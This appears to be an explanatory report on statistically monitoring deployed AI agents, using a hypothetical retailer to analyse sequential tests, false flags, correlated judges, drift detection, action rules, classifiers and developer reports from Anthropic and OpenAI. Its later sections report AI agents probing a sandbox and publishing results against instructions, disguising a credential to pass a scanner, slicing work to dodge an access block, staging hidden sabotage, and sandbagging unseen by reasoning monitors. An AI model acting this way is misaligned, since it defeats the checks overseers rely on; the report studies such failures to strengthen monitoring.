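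The choice of the bad rate affects how small a breach the test can reliably detect. At a true rate of 3 in 100,000, the retailer has three times as many violations as it promised, yet the evidence tends to fall because violations are too rare to offset the clean sessions between them. The evidence tends to grow only when the true rate exceeds 3.9 in 100,000. A test against 2 in 100,000 would catch smaller breaches, but it needs about 1.8 million sessions on average to detect a rate of exactly 2 in 100,000, which takes nearly two days at full coverage and six months at 1%. The retailer can run both tests and raise the alarm based on the average of their evidence, since a gambler who splits her dollar between two such bets still has no advantage.

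None of this requires the sessions to be independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that a deployed model's interactions depend on one another because users adapt to earlier answers, retrieval sources change and tools create feedback loops. The betting argument requires only that, given everything that has happened so far, the next session has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous. If someone posts a trick on a forum and 50 people copy it within the hour, that condition fails and the alarm will probably sound. It would be odd to call that a false alarm, even if the average over the year stays within the limit.

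The same method can also certify that a rate is low. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses an e-process that bets against the claim that a language model's error rate is at or above a limit, so the evidence against that claim grows with correct answers. Applied to G3, the largest permitted bet multiplies the evidence by 1.00001 after each clean session and reduces it to zero at the first violation. The evidence reaches 20, which corresponds to 95% confidence, after about 300,000 clean sessions, in line with the rule of three. A bet half that size needs about 600,000 clean sessions, but each violation only halves the evidence, and another 139,000 clean sessions restore it.

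Sequential tests can also run inside a single session. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, which uses a second model to score an agent's trajectory after each step. The test measures evidence of failure by dividing the probability of those scores in failed trajectories by their probability in successful ones. Developers have to estimate both probabilities from past trajectories, so the false-alarm guarantee depends on how representative those trajectories are.

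### Noticing a change after a good month

Wald's test has a serious flaw as a permanent monitor: normal operation drives the evidence for a rise in violations so low that the test is slow to detect a later one. On a normal day with ten dangerous sessions, the violations multiply the evidence by 10¹⁰ while the clean sessions divide it by about 10³⁹, which leaves roughly 10⁻²⁹. If the rate rises tenfold the next morning, the evidence must first recover from that drop, and the alarm takes more than 12 hours. After a month of such days, it would take two weeks.

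CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, fixes this by never letting the evidence fall below 1. The alarm then comes about 70 minutes after the change, on average, no matter how long the agent behaved well beforehand.

The drawback is that the test will eventually raise a false alarm, because it in effect keeps restarting. The guarantee therefore concerns the average run length, which is the average number of observations before a false alarm. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) explains that detectors built from e-processes have an average run length at least as large as their threshold. For a threshold of 1,000, that is 1,000 sessions, or less than a minute and a half of the retailer's traffic, which would be worthless on its own. But this general bound is very loose here. With both rates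 specified, one can calculate the run length directly, and it is about 31 million sessions, or one false alarm a month. A threshold of 10,000 would reduce that to one in about ten months, but would delay a true alarm by about 24 minutes. The better threshold depends on how much a needless stop costs.

### Full coverage or a sample

Judging 1% of sessions costs a hundredth as much, and everything takes a hundred times as long:

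| | All sessions | 1% of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collect 300,000 judged sessions | 7.2 hours | 30 days |
| Average time to alarm, rate of 1 in 10,000 | 80 minutes | 5.6 days |
| Dangerous sessions before that alarm | about 6 | about 560 |
| Chance of examining one particular violation | 100% | 1% |

Sampling may be acceptable for a slow check on a rate that seldom changes. It is close to useless for G1, because a single exposed record breaks the guarantee and a 1% sample would miss that record 99 times out of 100. A common compromise is to run a fast monitor on every session and have a slower reviewer read only the sessions it flags. This covers all of the retailer's sessions, but the results are subject to the monitor's missed violations and false alarms.

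### A thousand false flags a day

Suppose the safety classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. (Both numbers are assumptions, and real monitors vary widely.) With 10 dangerous sessions among a million, a day's flags are

- true flags: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- false flags: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Of the 1,009 sessions flagged each day, 9 are dangerous, so precision is about 0.9%. The monitor is right about 99.9% of harmless sessions, but they are so much more common than dangerous ones that it produces more than a hundred false flags for every true one. Reading the flags at three minutes each takes 50 hours of staff time a day. If the agent improves and dangerous sessions fall to one a day, precision falls to 0.09%. For half of its flags to be true at the original rate of dangerous sessions, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of 9 in a million.

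A retailer can't page someone a thousand times a day, but it can add a second review, say by a larger model that keeps 90% of true flags and 1% of false ones. That leaves about eighteen alerts a day, which is manageable. Of these, 8.1 are true and 10 are false, a precision of about 45%. The two stages together catch 81% of violations, down from 90% with the first stage alone.

### When both reviewers make the same mistake

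The calculation assumes that the two reviews err independently. In other words, the sessions that fooled the classifier are no harder for the second model than any others. This is doubtful from the start, since the false flags are exactly the harmless sessions that looked dangerous to a trained model. (A chemistry teacher asking which products to keep apart, for instance.)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested the assumption of independent errors on models that judge which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right over 90% of the time on one benchmark. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. If the retailer's second reviewer kept 7.7% of the false flags instead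 of 1%, 77 would remain each day, and precision would be under 10%.

That transfer is only illustrative, because choosing the better answer is a different task from spotting dangerous advice. But much weaker dependence would have a similar effect. If the second model wrongly flagged 1% of all harmless sessions, and its errors had a correlation of 0.05 with the classifier's, it would keep about 17% of the classifier's false flags. Precision would then drop below 5%.

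More reviewers help less than one might hope. With n judges and an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if they had been independent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped.

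Mixing different kinds of model seems more promising. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading commercial models and those of small open-weight models. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges. However, a majority vote of the three strong models from different companies was still more accurate on that benchmark.

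The retailer can measure the figure it needs, which is the second reviewer's error rate on sessions the classifier has already flagged. The classifier flags a thousand sessions a day, so staff can label a few days' worth to learn whether the second reviewer keeps 1% of the false alarms or 17%.

### Correcting a measured rate

A flag count can be converted into an estimate of the true rate if the monitor's error rates are known. Write m for the share of sessions flagged, r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and θ for the true rate of dangerous sessions. Flags come from both dangerous and harmless sessions, so

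m = rθ + f(1 − θ), and therefore θ = (m − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both apply it to language models that grade other models. The estimator works well for common failures. Suppose a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 5.45% of sessions as unhelpful. The corrected rate is 5%, and if the false-positive rate is really 1.1%, the corrected rate falls only to 4.9%.

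The formula breaks down for G3. The classifier flags about 0.1009% of sessions, and with f = 0.1% the formula correctly returns 1 in 100,000. But if f is really 0.099%, it returns 2.1 in 100,000, and if f is 0.11%, it returns a negative number. To estimate the true rate to within about 1 in a million, the retailer would have to measure f on roughly a billion labelled harmless sessions, nearly three years of its traffic. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates and their intervals can become unstable when the labelled set is small, as nearly any labelled set would be for a rate this low.

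Raw flags are also a poor input for the sequential test. A tenfold rise in dangerous sessions adds only about 80 flags to the usual thousand, so the test would need more than two days to detect it instead of 71 minutes. An increase in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.11% would add 100 flags and look like a similar rise in dangerous sessions.

The retailer should instead have people check the flags and count the confirmed violations. This removes false positives, so the retailer has to correct only for recall. Nine confirmed violations at 90% recall suggest ten real ones. Recall is hard to measure because the violation the classifier missed is somewhere among 999,000 unflagged sessions. Planted conversations give an estimate if they resemble the dangerous conversations customers actually have.

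### Drift in the traffic and in the model

Confirmed violations are slow and expensive to collect, so operators also look for drift, which might signal a problem before anyone has judged a session dangerous.

Conformal martingales are one general method for detecting change. The monitor scores how strange each new session is and ranks it among the earlier ones. As long as nothing has changed, each rank is equally likely, so a gambler who bets that new sessions will rank as unusually strange makes no money on average. Large winnings therefore signal a change. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that this method raises an alarm at any change, harmful or not. For example, the retailer's customers ask about different things in December than in July, which would set off an alarm every year.

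Their alternative tracks the error rate itself. It computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate before deployment and a lower confidence bound on the live rate that stays valid under continuous monitoring. The alarm sounds only when the live lower bound exceeds the pre-deployment upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. They tested the method on a network that reads handwritten digits, using several kinds of image distortion. Only shifting the digits within the image consistently reduced accuracy, though this was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. The method needs true labels for at least some cases, even if they arrive late, so for G3 people would still have to check flags.

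Zhou and colleagues address a different weakness, the need to decide in advance which change to look for. In their method, the gambler keeps revising her guess about what has changed. One version asks a language model to propose yes-or-no questions that might separate recent data from older data. They tested it at the University of California, San Francisco, on an AI scribe that drafts doctors' notes, using notes from the 60 days before and after a known model update. The adaptive monitors detected the update substantially faster than monitors with a fixed target. The questions also showed that the update had improved the notes, since doctors less often had to restructure the draft or delete unnecessary text.

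Simpler detectors tuned on one model can fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed CUSUM rules for drift within long conversations on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. The rules caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations on one model and 1 of 18 on the other. A simple threshold rule caught 11 and 16, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. A retailer that changes its model should therefore expect to recalibrate its drift alarms.

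A customer may not know that the model has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes that a customer may have to detect from outside, including fine-tuning (further training), compression and a new system prompt. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a very cheap way to detect such changes. They send the single letter "x", request one token (a word or piece of a word) in reply, and record the probabilities that the model assigned to the likeliest candidates. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so a statistical test compares their averages from two periods. In the laboratory, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The main limitation is that only 23% of the services they could reach through the gateway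 OpenRouter returned the probabilities.

Hourly checks on 189 live services over more than four months detected 37 likely changes. Services from the provider Fireworks changed about 2.2 times a year each, and those from Chutes about 0.8 times. The test can't show whether a change made a model more dangerous, but any change matters for G3 because the rule of three assumes a constant violation rate. If the provider replaces the model after the retailer has collected 200,000 clean sessions, those sessions are evidence only about the old model, and the count restarts at zero.

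## Controlled tests of how often monitors catch violations

The figure of a thousand false flags a day for the retailer assumed a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Researchers measure these rates by preparing cases whose correct answer they already know, running the monitor on them and counting what it flags. Recall is the share of harmful cases flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases flagged, so a full test needs both kinds. Several published tests include only harmful cases, so a monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them.

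### Rules on an agent's actions

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing rules about what an agent may do. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. For G2, the trigger would be a call to the refund tool, the conditions would be that the amount exceeds $200 and no manager has approved the refund, and the response would be to ask a manager. The response can also be to stop the agent, carry out a prepared action, or tell the agent which rule it is about to break and let it plan again.

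Their first test gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent refused some and planned to run a program in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of those programs. The researchers read these, judged 58 harmless and let them through, so precision was 83%. That figure would not apply to the retailer, whose traffic is nearly all harmless.

The paper reports that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe programs, although they flagged only 333 of the 422 programs (79%). Most of the difference comes from two categories in which the agent wrote programs without the flaw it had been asked to include. Outside those two categories, the rules did not flag 31 programs. If all 31 were harmful, the rules caught 275 of 306 harmful programs, a recall of 90%. That average includes one category in which the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs.

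A second test, with a simulated household robot, did include harmless tasks. The agent carried out as many as 79% of the hazardous instructions in some categories without rules, and none in any of the ten categories with them. The rules also lowered its success rate on safe tasks from 58.62% to 54.26%, a loss of about one in 13 of the safe tasks it could otherwise do. In a third test, on a driving simulator, the rules prevented all the traffic violations in eight scenarios.

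Checking a rule's conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agents' runs lasted 10 to 25 seconds on average. The retailer could therefore check every action in every session. (A rule that asks a person for approval takes as long as the person does.)

Writing the rules is the greater burden. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a few examples, then tested them on new cases. The rules stopped 87% of the risky programs and 96% of the household hazards, and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. One rule banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a houseplant. It is hard to tell how often the rules blocked safe actions like this, because the paper calls the 96% "precision" and gives a separate "recall" of 71%, but also describes the 96% as the share of risky cases stopped, which is normally called recall.

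### Predicting a violation before it happens

A rule of this kind reacts to the action the agent is about to take, which may be too late. Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun (2026), in *ProbGuard*, estimate the risk several steps ahead with a Markov chain. Building and using the chain takes four steps:

1. People choose a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state.
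2. Software records runs of the agent and counts how often each state follows each other state. In the paper's kitchen example, the agent went from "stove off" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 cases, so that move gets a probability of 16.85%.
3. While the agent works, the monitor calculates the probability that it will never reach an unsafe state from where it is now.
4. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor intervenes.

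Suppose the retailer's agent has refused a $340 refund and the customer is insisting. In past runs, 60% of such moments led to a safe end of the session, 30% to another round of insisting and 10% to an unapproved payment. If h is the probability that an unapproved payment eventually happens, then

h = 0.1 + 0.3h, and therefore h = 0.1 / 0.7 ≈ 0.14

The probability of staying safe is about 86%. With a threshold of 90%, the monitor would step in now, although the agent has done nothing wrong yet.

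ProbGuard tested its monitor on Apollo, a driving system that doesn't use a language model, and on a household agent that runs on GPT-4o-mini. In driving, the monitor warned before the violation in all seven test scenarios, but how early it warned depended on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. At 0.5, it raised false alarms in 75% of the safe scenarios. The longest warning in the paper, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, at which the monitor also flagged every safe scenario.

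Even at the best threshold, counting all seven violations as caught overstates the monitor's performance, because three of the warnings came less than a second before the violation. One came only 0.01 seconds before, which was too late to use because the monitor needs about 0.1 seconds for each calculation.

The household results depend as much on the response as on the threshold:

| Response and threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
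|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent, 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent, 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent, 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent, 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent and let it plan again, 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevents nearly all the unsafe outcomes because it blocks nearly everything the agent does. Warning the agent seems better for most purposes, since it removes about two thirds of the unsafe outcomes and keeps four fifths of the completed tasks. It still leaves one task in seven unsafe, which would be far too many for G1, the promise that no customer sees another customer's record.

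Each household calculation took about 430 milliseconds. Computing the answers for all states in advance cut this to under 50 milliseconds for chains of up to 32 states. That is manageable, but the number of states doubles with each added yes-or-no fact.

The chain's probabilities are rough because ProbGuard used only 30 recorded runs per scenario. For driving, it would have taken 185 to 1,016 runs to be 95% confident that the calculated risk is within 0.1 of the true risk. For the household tasks, a stronger version of this guarantee would have taken between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Even then, the guarantee would cover only sampling error. The method also assumes that the next step depends only on the current state, so if the facts chosen to describe that state omit something that matters, such as how angry the customer is, more runs won't correct the estimate.

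### Trained classifiers and probes

Rules and chains both need someone to define the unsafe event, and nobody can define dangerous advice exactly. A classifier learns from examples instead. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. Developers write a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model generates training examples from it. The output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it before it is finished.

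Anthropic tested the pair of classifiers with 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to ignore its restrictions. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. At that rate, the retailer would see about 3,800 extra refusals a day.

The company's successor system, published in January 2026 as *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. In the first of two stages, a lightweight check covers all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a classifier that uses more computation. Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, or about 500 refusals a day for a service of the retailer's size. The design needs about a fortieth of the computation that a single large classifier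 of the same type would use to check all traffic.

Part of the saving comes from probes. A probe is a very small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes text. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) tested probes that look for misuse in cyberattacks. Earlier designs trained on short texts did badly on long ones. New designs did better on long texts, but the probes also needed varied training examples to handle other changes, such as conversations with many turns. Using a probe first and a language model for the doubtful cases gave the best balance of accuracy and cost.

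Attacks on agents often come through text the agent reads while working, such as a web page with hidden instructions. Meta's LlamaFirewall combines a jailbreak classifier, a check on the agent's chain of thought and a scanner for insecure code. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that LlamaFirewall cut the success rate of attacks on a standard test by 90%, to 1.75%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would still have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

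### Language models that review actions and reasoning

A language model can also act as the monitor, using written instructions instead of special training. In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for the "auto mode" of its coding assistant Claude Code, in which a model approves or blocks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. The complete system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from real use. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it shouldn't go, and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user had asked for.

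A false-positive rate of 0.4% per action adds up over a long task. If errors were independent, a task with 50 harmless actions would have an 18% chance of at least one wrong block. The 17% miss rate is based on nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The monitor missed real violations three times as often as invented ones, which is suggestive, but the two test sets contained different kinds of violation, so comparing them directly is risky.

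The alternative is human approval. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, says that employees' reviews of the agent's commands seem weak at catching malicious ones, even when the disguise is simple. Nearly all reviews turn up nothing malicious, so people stop looking carefully.

The same report describes a language-model supervisor that reads the trajectories of coding sessions inside the company and looks for sabotage. Anthropic tested it on four sets of staged cases:

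| Staged cases | Number | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle attacks with simulated tool results | 187 | 91% |
| Simple attacks from the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% |
| Attacks from researchers working with Apollo Research, a safety organisation | 46 | 98% |
| Real sessions that staff had edited to contain sabotage | 5 | 100% |

The sets with perfect scores are small. By the rule of three, 37 catches out of 37 are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 8%. An exact calculation is better for the set of only five edited sessions, and it gives an upper bound of 45%. Unfortunately, those five sessions are probably the most realistic cases in the table.

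The report gives no false-positive rate for these tests, which covered only the first stage of monitoring. On real sessions, a second model discards common false alarms, a third summarises the rest, and a researcher reads the summaries and a small number of full sessions. Every stage can lose a true violation. If the later stages together kept 80% of the violations caught by the first, a first-stage recall of 91% would fall to 73% overall. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not evaluate its automatic monitors end to end.

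Anthropic also ran Opus 4.6 through SHADE-Arena, a test in which researchers instruct a model to complete a hidden side task while it appears to work only on its main one. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when it could reason in text that a monitor read, and 16% of the time without such reasoning. A model can fail by botching one of the tasks as well as by being caught, so the 82% failure rate with reasoning does not measure how often the monitor catches violations. Anthropic does not treat the result as strong evidence, partly because it has no human scores for comparison and did not train the model specifically for the test.

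METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report and a revised version from 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision (METR, 2026).

Reading a model's chain of thought can reveal a plan before the model acts on it, but only if the plan appears there. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text is a complete and accurate account of how it reached its answer. It makes the weaker claim that Opus 4.6 can't do complicated step-by-step reasoning about something without mentioning it legibly. As evidence, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, which should have destroyed any code hidden in the original wording, and the model's performance didn't suffer.

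This leaves simple misbehaviour uncovered. A model can do a slightly worse job than it is capable of without a long plan, so a monitor that reads its reasoning may find nothing to flag. For the retailer, reading the chain of thought might expose an agent working out how to split a refund into three. It would be much less useful for catching a bad answer about cleaning products, which the agent may give without any reasoning about danger.

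### Safe actions and finished tasks

A monitor can block most forbidden actions and still leave the operator with a useless service. One study in the survey by Dantas and colleagues tested two open-weight models on simulated customer-service tasks much like the retailer's. The monitor blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. After a block, they often tried another forbidden action, such as inventing a customer's identification number, and kept failing until the task ended.

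The survey calls this gap the "verifier tax". Dantas and colleagues themselves hypothesize that agents handle refusals badly because they rarely see them in training, but none of the 38 studies tests this. Both models in the experiment were fairly small, so stronger models may recover better.

Another system in the survey, Agent-C, avoids the dead end by checking the agent's output while the model generates it and steering the model towards a permitted action. With Agent-C, the share of GPT-5's runs that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success rate rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Agent-C works only where someone has stated the rules formally, and its developers tested it only on retail and airline tasks.

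Any test of the retailer's monitor should count three outcomes: tasks done safely, tasks done unsafely and tasks not done. If the agent always handed the customer to a person after a blocked refund, most of the tasks not done would be an inconvenience. But the block only postpones the problem if the agent keeps looking for another way to pay.

### What each kind of monitor can promise

Dantas and colleagues compare the methods by the strength of the promise that each supports. Their findings come down to this:

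| Method | What it can promise | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Check of a fixed workflow before release | No run of that workflow breaks the checked rule | Doesn't cover plans that the agent makes up as it goes |
| Rules on actions | The agent takes no action that a rule forbids | Covers single steps or short sequences |
| Prediction from past runs | A warning with an estimated probability | Depends on the recorded runs and the chosen states |
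| Classifiers and language-model reviewers | No formal promise, only a measured error rate | May fail on cases unlike those in the test |

The first method is worth having even though it covers the least. The program AgentProof checked 18 agent workflows, and 55% of them failed a rule that required human approval at a certain point. Each check took less than a second for workflows of up to 5,000 steps. The retailer could have used a check like this to find that its new store-credit function bypassed the manager, if someone had included the function in the workflow.

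Every formal guarantee also depends on stating the rule correctly, because a monitor that enforces a wrongly translated rule can report full compliance even when the system breaks the intended rule. The survey cites a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. The translations were grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. GPT-4o is now an old model, and planning problems are not safety rules, so the exact numbers matter less than the gap between them.

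The evidence behind all these comparisons is weak. Dantas and colleagues graded nine of the field's main claims with GRADE, a system medical researchers use to rate how much they can trust a body of evidence. Seven claims received the lowest grade, "Very Low", which means the true figure probably differs substantially from the published one. These seven include AgentSpec's and Agent-C's perfect scores, ProbGuard's warning times and the verifier tax. The grading was fairly lenient, since every claim started at the top grade and lost points for specific faults.

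### Staged violations and unknown ones

A staged test measures how well a monitor catches violations that someone anticipated. AgentSpec based its rules for the coding agent on descriptions of the same 25 categories that appeared in the test. It developed the rules on a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, which guards against rules that fit only particular examples. But the test doesn't measure how well the rules catch violations outside those 25 categories.

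The effect on recall can be large. Suppose the retailer's classifier catches 95% of the kinds of dangerous advice in its test set and 40% of any other kind. If a fifth of real violations are of other kinds, recall in production is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84

If half are, recall falls to about 68%, while the test result stays at 95%. The retailer doesn't know the actual share, because the classifier tends to miss the violations that would reveal it.

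Red-teaming comes closer to testing the unknown cases, because attackers can invent methods that the developers didn't foresee. Anthropic's two classifier systems went through more than 3,000 and more than 1,700 hours of it. But the attackers were looking for answers on topics the company had forbidden, so their search would also miss an agent that causes harm in a way nobody listed.

In some tests, researchers plant the fault in the model being examined. The *Sabotage Risk Report* describes one exercise in which researchers used instructions to give versions of a model hidden quirks. An automated audit found 7 out of 10 without human help. Researchers tried hard to hide the bad behaviour in only one of Anthropic's three main exercises of this type. All three used weaker models than Opus 4.6, so the success rates may not hold for a model that is better at hiding things.

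The retailer can roughly estimate how well its classifier catches unfamiliar kinds of violation by leaving whole categories out of training. For example, it could train the classifier without any examples about medicines and then test it on dangerous advice about medicines. Repeating this for each category gives a recall for kinds of violation the classifier has never seen, which is likely to be a better guide to production than the ordinary test score. This recall may still be too high, because the person who chose the categories had already thought of all of them.

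## What developers report from monitors on live systems

Unlike in a staged test, nobody knows in advance which cases in live traffic are violations. A developer can report what its monitors flagged and what people noticed in other ways, but it has to infer any violations that both missed.

### Five months of internal coding sessions

OpenAI described in March 2026 how it monitors the coding agents that its staff use. These agents can read parts of the company's systems, including the code behind its safeguards, and in some cases could try to change that code. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's own models. The monitor reads the complete session, including the chain of thought and the results of every tool call. It assigns a category and a severity level within 30 minutes of the session's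 end, and staff then investigate the suspicious cases.

OpenAI gave these figures for the first five months:

- The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the agents' traffic.
- It reviewed tens of millions of trajectories.
- About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity.
- No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

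Coverage is high, but the missing 0.1% of 20 million sessions is still 20,000 sessions. These come mainly from custom or local setups, where other standard controls may be missing too.

The 1,000 alerts amount to at most one in 20,000 sessions, but that isn't the rate of misbehaviour. Many of the alerts came from staff testing the system. Suppose 600 were tests and half of the other 400 were false alarms, which leaves 200 real cases among the alerts. If the monitor's recall is 50%, the total number of real cases is 400, and if its recall is 5%, the total is 4,000.

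The count of zero at the top level has the same problem. If the monitor caught every such case, finding none in 20 million sessions would put their rate below about 1 in 7 million. But an agent with a hidden plan would try to keep the monitor from detecting it, and the monitor may share blind spots with agents from the same developer. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses on real traffic.

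OpenAI had two kinds of partial evidence about how much its monitor misses. First, the monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, along with others they had not. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were 20, catching all of them would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 14%. Employees also tend to report what is easy to see. Second, the monitor got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI noted that the test is easier than real use in several respects.

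Reviews can also come too late to prevent harm. If an agent deletes a database in the first minute of a six-hour session, the review may arrive six and a half hours later. Tarre notes that faster reviews could eventually allow checks before an action takes effect.

The alerts were useful even though the monitor's recall, the share of incidents it catches, was unknown. In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, splitting the work into small steps so that no step looked suspicious. It eventually switched to a method that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this behaviour and rewrote them, which made similar incidents rarer but did not eliminate them.

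### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

In 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model. The model was more persistent than earlier ones, which usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction.

In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's rules, which asked for submissions on a public website. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then published its result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. A fast stop could not have undone that disclosure, nor would it if the retailer's agent had shown a customer record to a stranger.

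In another incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential, so the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner. It openly wrote that this was its purpose, both to the user and in its chain of thought. The scanner checked only single actions and missed the disguised credential, but someone reading the session would almost certainly have noticed what the model was doing.

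The trajectory monitor that OpenAI built in response checks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. When it pauses a session, the user decides what happens next. This is sensible because the user knows the task best, but the user also wants it finished and may be too quick to call an alarm false.

OpenAI built tests from these failures and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in real use. It also noticed that its models remembered instructions less well in long sessions, and trained the new model to retain them.

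The replay that OpenAI ran before restoring access is a limited test of the monitor. The model's behaviour varies from run to run and the reconstructed environment is imperfect, so the model may not repeat the bad action. If a replay raises no alert, someone has to read the session to find out whether the monitor missed something or there was nothing to catch.

In one of the missed actions that OpenAI rated low severity, the model tried to connect to other employees' machines without a good reason, and failed. In another, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. If the rating reflects only the damage done, a violation can be rated minor just because it happened to fail.

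Limited access followed, with better tools for users to inspect what the model had done. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less often. OpenAI says this has not weakened the safeguards. That may be true, but a monitor that interrupts less can also catch less, so it needs to be tested again on the known failures after each adjustment.

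### More workloads under watch

The 99.9% figure from March covered only OpenAI's coding agents in internal use. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of its leading models and on those models' main runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It had not monitored every run in which a model used tools, so an evaluation could give an agent powerful tools without any monitoring.

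OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August it decided that a newer model, Astra, might have critical capabilities for cyberattacks, and extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that workloads that did not meet the new safeguards had to pause until they did.

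The new monitor runs probes at every token and passes possible problems to automated investigators, which use progressively more computation. The investigators check the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The monitor pages staff for the most serious alerts, and the 30-minute pause rule applies.

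OpenAI estimates that its safety monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though this varies a lot between workloads. It will not bill customers for the extra computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

### What a customer's own agent gets

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it extended a similar monitor to customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that it covers all external use of Astra with tools. The technical documentation, OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, is less sweeping. Suppose the retailer's agent runs on Astra. The protection then depends on which of OpenAI's programming interfaces (APIs) the retailer's software uses:

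| Interface | Monitor checks the session | Retailer can receive alerts | Monitor can stop the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with a supported method of preserving the conversation's context | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, without such a method | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chat Completions API | No | No | No |

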